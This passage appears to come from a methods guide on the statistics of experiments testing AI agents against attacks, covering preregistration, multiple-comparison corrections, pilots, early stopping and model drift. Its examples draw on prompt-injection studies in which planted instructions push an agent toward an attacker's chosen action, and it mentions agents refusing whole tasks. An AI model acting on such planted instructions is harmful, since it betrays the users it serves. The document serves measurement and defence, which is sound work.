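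The plan's rule for retries can matter as much as the choice of test. If the agent refuses the whole task in a fifth of runs, a team that counts refusals as runs without an event might measure an event rate of 12%, while a team that reruns them until the agent complies would measure 15%. Under Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers decide how to handle this in advance and give verbatim prompts and exact model versions. If a language model scores the runs, the plan also needs to include the judge's version and prompt.

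In the template, researchers also report the history of the pilot, including how many prompts and models they tried. This answers a common objection to preregistration, that researchers can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro concedes that researchers can still lie about the history.

The team then has to prove that the plan came first. It can publish a *hash*, a short string computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the hash. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but someone else, such as a public registry, has to record the date. *Decision Hijacking* recorded the design of one of its experiments with a hash "before analysis", which leaves unclear whether data collection had already begun.

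### Several primary comparisons

Suppose the company funds three filters, and the team compares each one against having no filter. If it tests each comparison at 5%, the chance of at least one false positive could be nearly 15%. The *Holm correction*, published in 1979, keeps that chance at or below 5%. The team sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off.

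| Filter | p-value | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| B | 0.021 | 0.025 | Significant |
| C | 0.060 | 0.05 | Not significant |

The Bonferroni correction would test all three filters at the 0.0167 level and accept only filter A. Holm's method is never stricter, but it can still accept none of the filters. With p-values of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.030, no filter passes because the smallest is above 0.0167.

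To see why the method works, suppose two of the three filters are useless. When the team reaches the first useless one, at least two p-values remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/2 = 0.025. The chance that either useless filter has a p-value below 0.025 is at most 5%.

The team can't know which comparison will face the strictest cut-off, so it should plan every comparison for 0.0167. In the simple design with independent runs, this raises the number of runs needed per arm from 354 to 472. With 354 runs per arm, the power at the strictest cut-off would be 66%.

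*Signed but Not Safe* planned for the strictest significance level in a family of three tests. At that level, the smallest detectable difference in its central comparison was about 12 percentage points. With a single test at the 5% level, it would have been about 10. Both figures treat the 144 pairs as independent, although the pairs came from 48 tasks, each under three kinds of attack, and the tasks came from six templates.

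Testing more hypotheses in one family requires more runs. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a protocol with five hypotheses in one Holm family, so its strictest cut-off is 1%. At that cut-off, the email team would need 526 runs per arm. The protocol starts from 47,520 runs, which cover 240 questions, three models, three limits on reasoning length and 22 combinations of languages. Zhu and Wang treat the number of questions as provisional until they complete their power analysis.

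### A pilot that computes no effects

Researchers can also specify in the plan what the pilot must show before the main study may start. In *Signed but Not Safe*, one agent reads a user's request and passes the requirements on to other agents. The event counted is a final decision that breaks a requirement. The pilot used six tasks from a separate set, and the researchers did not compare the agents' decisions with the right answers, so they could not be influenced by a promising effect.

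Besides the limits on badly formatted final answers, the pilot had to meet two others. At most 10% of the first agent's outputs could be unreadable or empty in any arm, and at most 10% of the verdicts from a checking model could be unreadable. The first pilot failed because, in the arms that used a standard data format, 67% of the first agent's outputs and all of the checking model's verdicts were unreadable. The model had wrapped correct answers in an extra layer, copying the labels in a worked example. The researchers changed the parser and added one sentence on formatting to the prompts in every arm. The second pilot had no such failures.

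Without the pass marks, this fault could have produced a false finding. The main study compared the checking model with an ordinary program that looks for broken requirements. The program caught 78.7% of bad decisions and the model caught 59.0%. The study counted an unreadable verdict as "no problem found", so with the fault in place the model would have appeared to catch nothing.

Passing the pilot check on one model doesn't show that another model would pass. With gpt-oss-20b, a model added later, the first agent produced no usable list of requirements in 22% of tasks, which would have exceeded the pilot's 10% limit. The researchers say that comparisons of that model's task success rate therefore partly reflect a formatting problem. They kept the parsing rule unchanged because they had already seen the results.

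A small pilot can also pass by luck. If the email team's true failure rate were 20%, a 20-run pilot would still meet a 10% limit about one time in five. A 100-run pilot would do so less than 1% of the time.

The plan for *Signed but Not Safe* went through eleven amendments, eight of them written after the researchers knew the first model's results. They froze each amendment before the runs or analysis it covered, and they promised not to add samples after seeing results. They did add two models, and they corrected each model's tests as a separate Holm family. Adding models this way is reasonable if readers can see every model considered, and the paper lists one it replaced and one it never ran. But three separate families allow up to three times the false-positive risk of one. The main effects were 36 to 60 percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

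### Effects too small to matter

A very large study can detect effects too small to matter. *Decision Hijacking* made 54,060 calls in its main experiments to a model that picks an action from a fixed list and reports a probability for each. One experiment tested whether a planted instruction works better when described as "directly related" to the user's task. The researchers set 0.02 as the smallest increase in the probability of the attacker's action that would matter.

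The claim of direct relatedness raised the probability by 0.0030 compared with a neutral introduction, with a 95% interval from 0.0010 to 0.0054. The increase was statistically significant and appeared for 25 of the 30 attacker goals. Because the whole interval lies below the 0.02 threshold, the researchers report a real shift that is too small to matter in practice. Without a threshold, a paper could easily have presented the same result as a new weakness.

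The paper doesn't say what decision the 0.02 threshold is based on, so a reader with different stakes might choose another figure. The threshold also applies to an average, and a small average shift doesn't rule out a larger one for a particular attacker goal. Every successful attack in that experiment came from a single goal, a request to dispatch emergency services. The calls cover only 510 cases, built from 30 attacker goals and 17 user contexts, and the researchers account for this in their intervals by resampling both goals and contexts.

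*Decision Hijacking* also accounts for the calls outside its main experiments. Of the 64,860 calls in the logs, 10,800 came from a preliminary run, a pilot with repeated calls and a short software check. Few papers give this breakdown, which lets readers judge how much exploration came first. The pilot wasn't entirely separate from the main study, because one interval in the main results comes from it.

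### Dropping an arm

For an experiment in a second task domain, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* dropped an agent under a preregistered rule after 120 pilot runs without a collapse. In a collapse, the agent's behaviour breaks down during a task.

After the 120 runs, the 95% upper limit on that agent's collapse rate was about 2.5%. Even at 2.5%, detecting a halving would take over 1,800 runs per arm, and the whole remaining experiment had only 1,200 runs. The rule saved money that would have bought almost no information. Because the rule existed before the pilot, nobody can accuse the researchers of dropping an agent whose results they disliked.

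The dropped agent was also the only one in that experiment from another vendor. Removing it halved the experiment and, as the paper acknowledges, left open whether the findings hold for independently developed models. Such rules also change what an average measures. If the email team tested six models and kept only those with events in the pilot, its average event rate would describe vulnerable models and be a poor estimate for models in general.

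The researchers logged a second change. They had planned to recheck 200 collapsed runs, but the archive contained only 106, so they rechecked them all.

### Correcting an error after the data are in

The same study shows why a team sometimes has to depart from its plan. The benchmark's scoring function resets a database and replays the correct solution to get a reference, without restoring the database's earlier state. The researchers' own software then scored each run a second time, so it often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. In this second scoring, 4,194 of 4,320 runs passed the database check.

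The researchers replayed every recorded action on a clean database, and only 2,883 runs passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's success rate by 24 to 34 percentage points, and the agent that had ranked first fell to third. Keeping the original scores because the planned procedure produced them would have preserved the error.

This correction is believable because the researchers applied the same procedure to every run, the 137 runs that had never passed through the faulty step kept their original scores, and the old and new scores were published side by side. The researchers needed the saved actions to do this, because they could not have regenerated the original runs. If the email team finds a scoring error, it should rescore all runs in both arms, preferably without knowing which arm each came from, and report both the old and new results.

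### Looking at the results early

Each look at the data is another chance to get a false positive. Five looks raise the false-positive rate to 14%, less than the 23% that five separate studies would give, because later looks include the earlier data.

*Group-sequential designs* use stricter cut-offs at each look at the data so that the total false-positive rate stays at 5%. Pocock (1977) proposed the same cut-off at every look. O'Brien and Fleming (1979) proposed cut-offs that start extremely strict and loosen to nearly 5% by the final look.

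| Share of runs completed | False-positive rate so far if every look uses 5% | Pocock cut-off | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 8.3% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 10.7% | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 14.2% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

For 80% power in the simple design, the team would have to plan for up to 435 runs per arm with Pocock's cut-offs, or 365 with O'Brien and Fleming's. The study is more likely to stop very early with Pocock's, but studies that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect. With Pocock's cut-offs, the study would stop at the first look, after 87 runs per arm, only if the observed drop were at least about 10 points, even if the true drop is 6.

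These cut-offs assume five equally spaced looks. A *confidence sequence*, an idea that Darling and Robbins introduced in 1967, lets the team look whenever it likes. It is a series of intervals, one after each new batch of data, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever misses the true value. In one version, based on a normal approximation, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

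standard error × √[(1 + r/n) × ln((n + r) / (0.0025 × r))]

Here n is the number of runs per arm so far, and r is a constant the team chooses in advance. With r at 42, the interval after 354 runs extends 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. To be sure of 80% power, the team would have to budget for about 680 runs per arm, although it could often stop sooner.

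Early looks are most useful when each run takes hours or costs hundreds of dollars. The email team's main study costs $1,000, so finishing it and testing once is simpler.

### Re-estimating the number of runs

An internal pilot, whose runs also count towards the final test, lets a team correct its sample size partway through. Wittes and Brittain proposed the idea in 1990. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* reports that researchers usually base the new size on the overall event rate when the outcome is yes-or-no.

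Suppose the email team uses the simple design, with 354 runs per arm and a new scenario for each run. It expects rates of 12% and 6%, which average 9%. Halfway through, after 177 runs in each arm, a script reports only the total number of events across both arms. The team expected about 32 but gets 46, which is 13% of the 354 runs completed so far.

The team keeps its 6-point target and places the two rates 3 points either side of 13%, at 16% and 10%. The sample-size formula then gives

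n = 7.85 × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.06² ≈ 490

The study therefore needs 136 more runs per arm than planned. If the target had been to halve the rate, the same 13% would have implied rates of 17.3% and 8.7%, and 233 runs per arm would have been enough. The plan has to state which target applies before anyone sees the total. It should also set a maximum number of runs that the company can afford. Many plans also don't allow the study to shrink below its original size.

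This adjustment hardly affects the false-positive rate, because the total is only weak evidence of the difference between the arms. But a team convinced that the unfiltered rate is 12% would take a total of 12% as a sign that the filter isn't working. The team should therefore calculate the new sample size from the rule alone.

### When the provider changes the model

Many teams test hosted models, which run on the provider's servers and can change or disappear during a study. If the email team finished all its unfiltered runs before starting the filtered ones, a model update could make a useless filter look effective. The same could happen if the team pooled the pilot runs with the main study.

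*Interleaving* prevents this by mixing filtered and unfiltered runs in random order, so that an update affects both arms about equally. If an update halves the event rate midway through the study and the filter has no effect, both arms average 9%. If the filter halves the rate under both versions, the arms average 9% and 4.5%. The comparison is still fair. However, the estimated drop of 4.5 points is an average over two models, and the company can use only one of them.

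*Decision Hijacking* interleaved its conditions and required every response to carry the same version number, treating any mismatch as a failure. This check catches model changes that come with a new version number. Vaccaro also recommends archiving complete inputs and outputs, because a hosted model's behaviour may change while its version identifier stays the same. The email team could also repeat a few fixed scenarios every day and check whether the results shift.

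Researchers can't interleave new runs with old ones. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, some arms came from an earlier period than the arms they were compared with. In one such comparison, translating only the tool descriptions into Chinese seemed to work 1.11 percentage points better than translating all the documents the agent read. The study had only 17% power to detect a difference that small, and the researchers report it as an observation without claiming that it is real.

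Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by using models they can download and keep. Before they freeze the design, each model must produce identical output when they repeat a set of test prompts. The email team can't do this because the company's agent runs on a hosted model.

The team needs a rule for what to do if the provider withdraws the model before the study is finished. It can prepare by running the scenarios in random order and finishing both arms of each one before starting the next. If the model is withdrawn after 30 of the 50 scenarios, the team still has a random sample of 30 with both arms complete, which gives about 64% power. It can analyse those 30 as planned and report the lower power, or start again on a new model with all 50. It should choose between these options in the plan, because a disappointing result from the first 30 would bias a later decision towards starting again.
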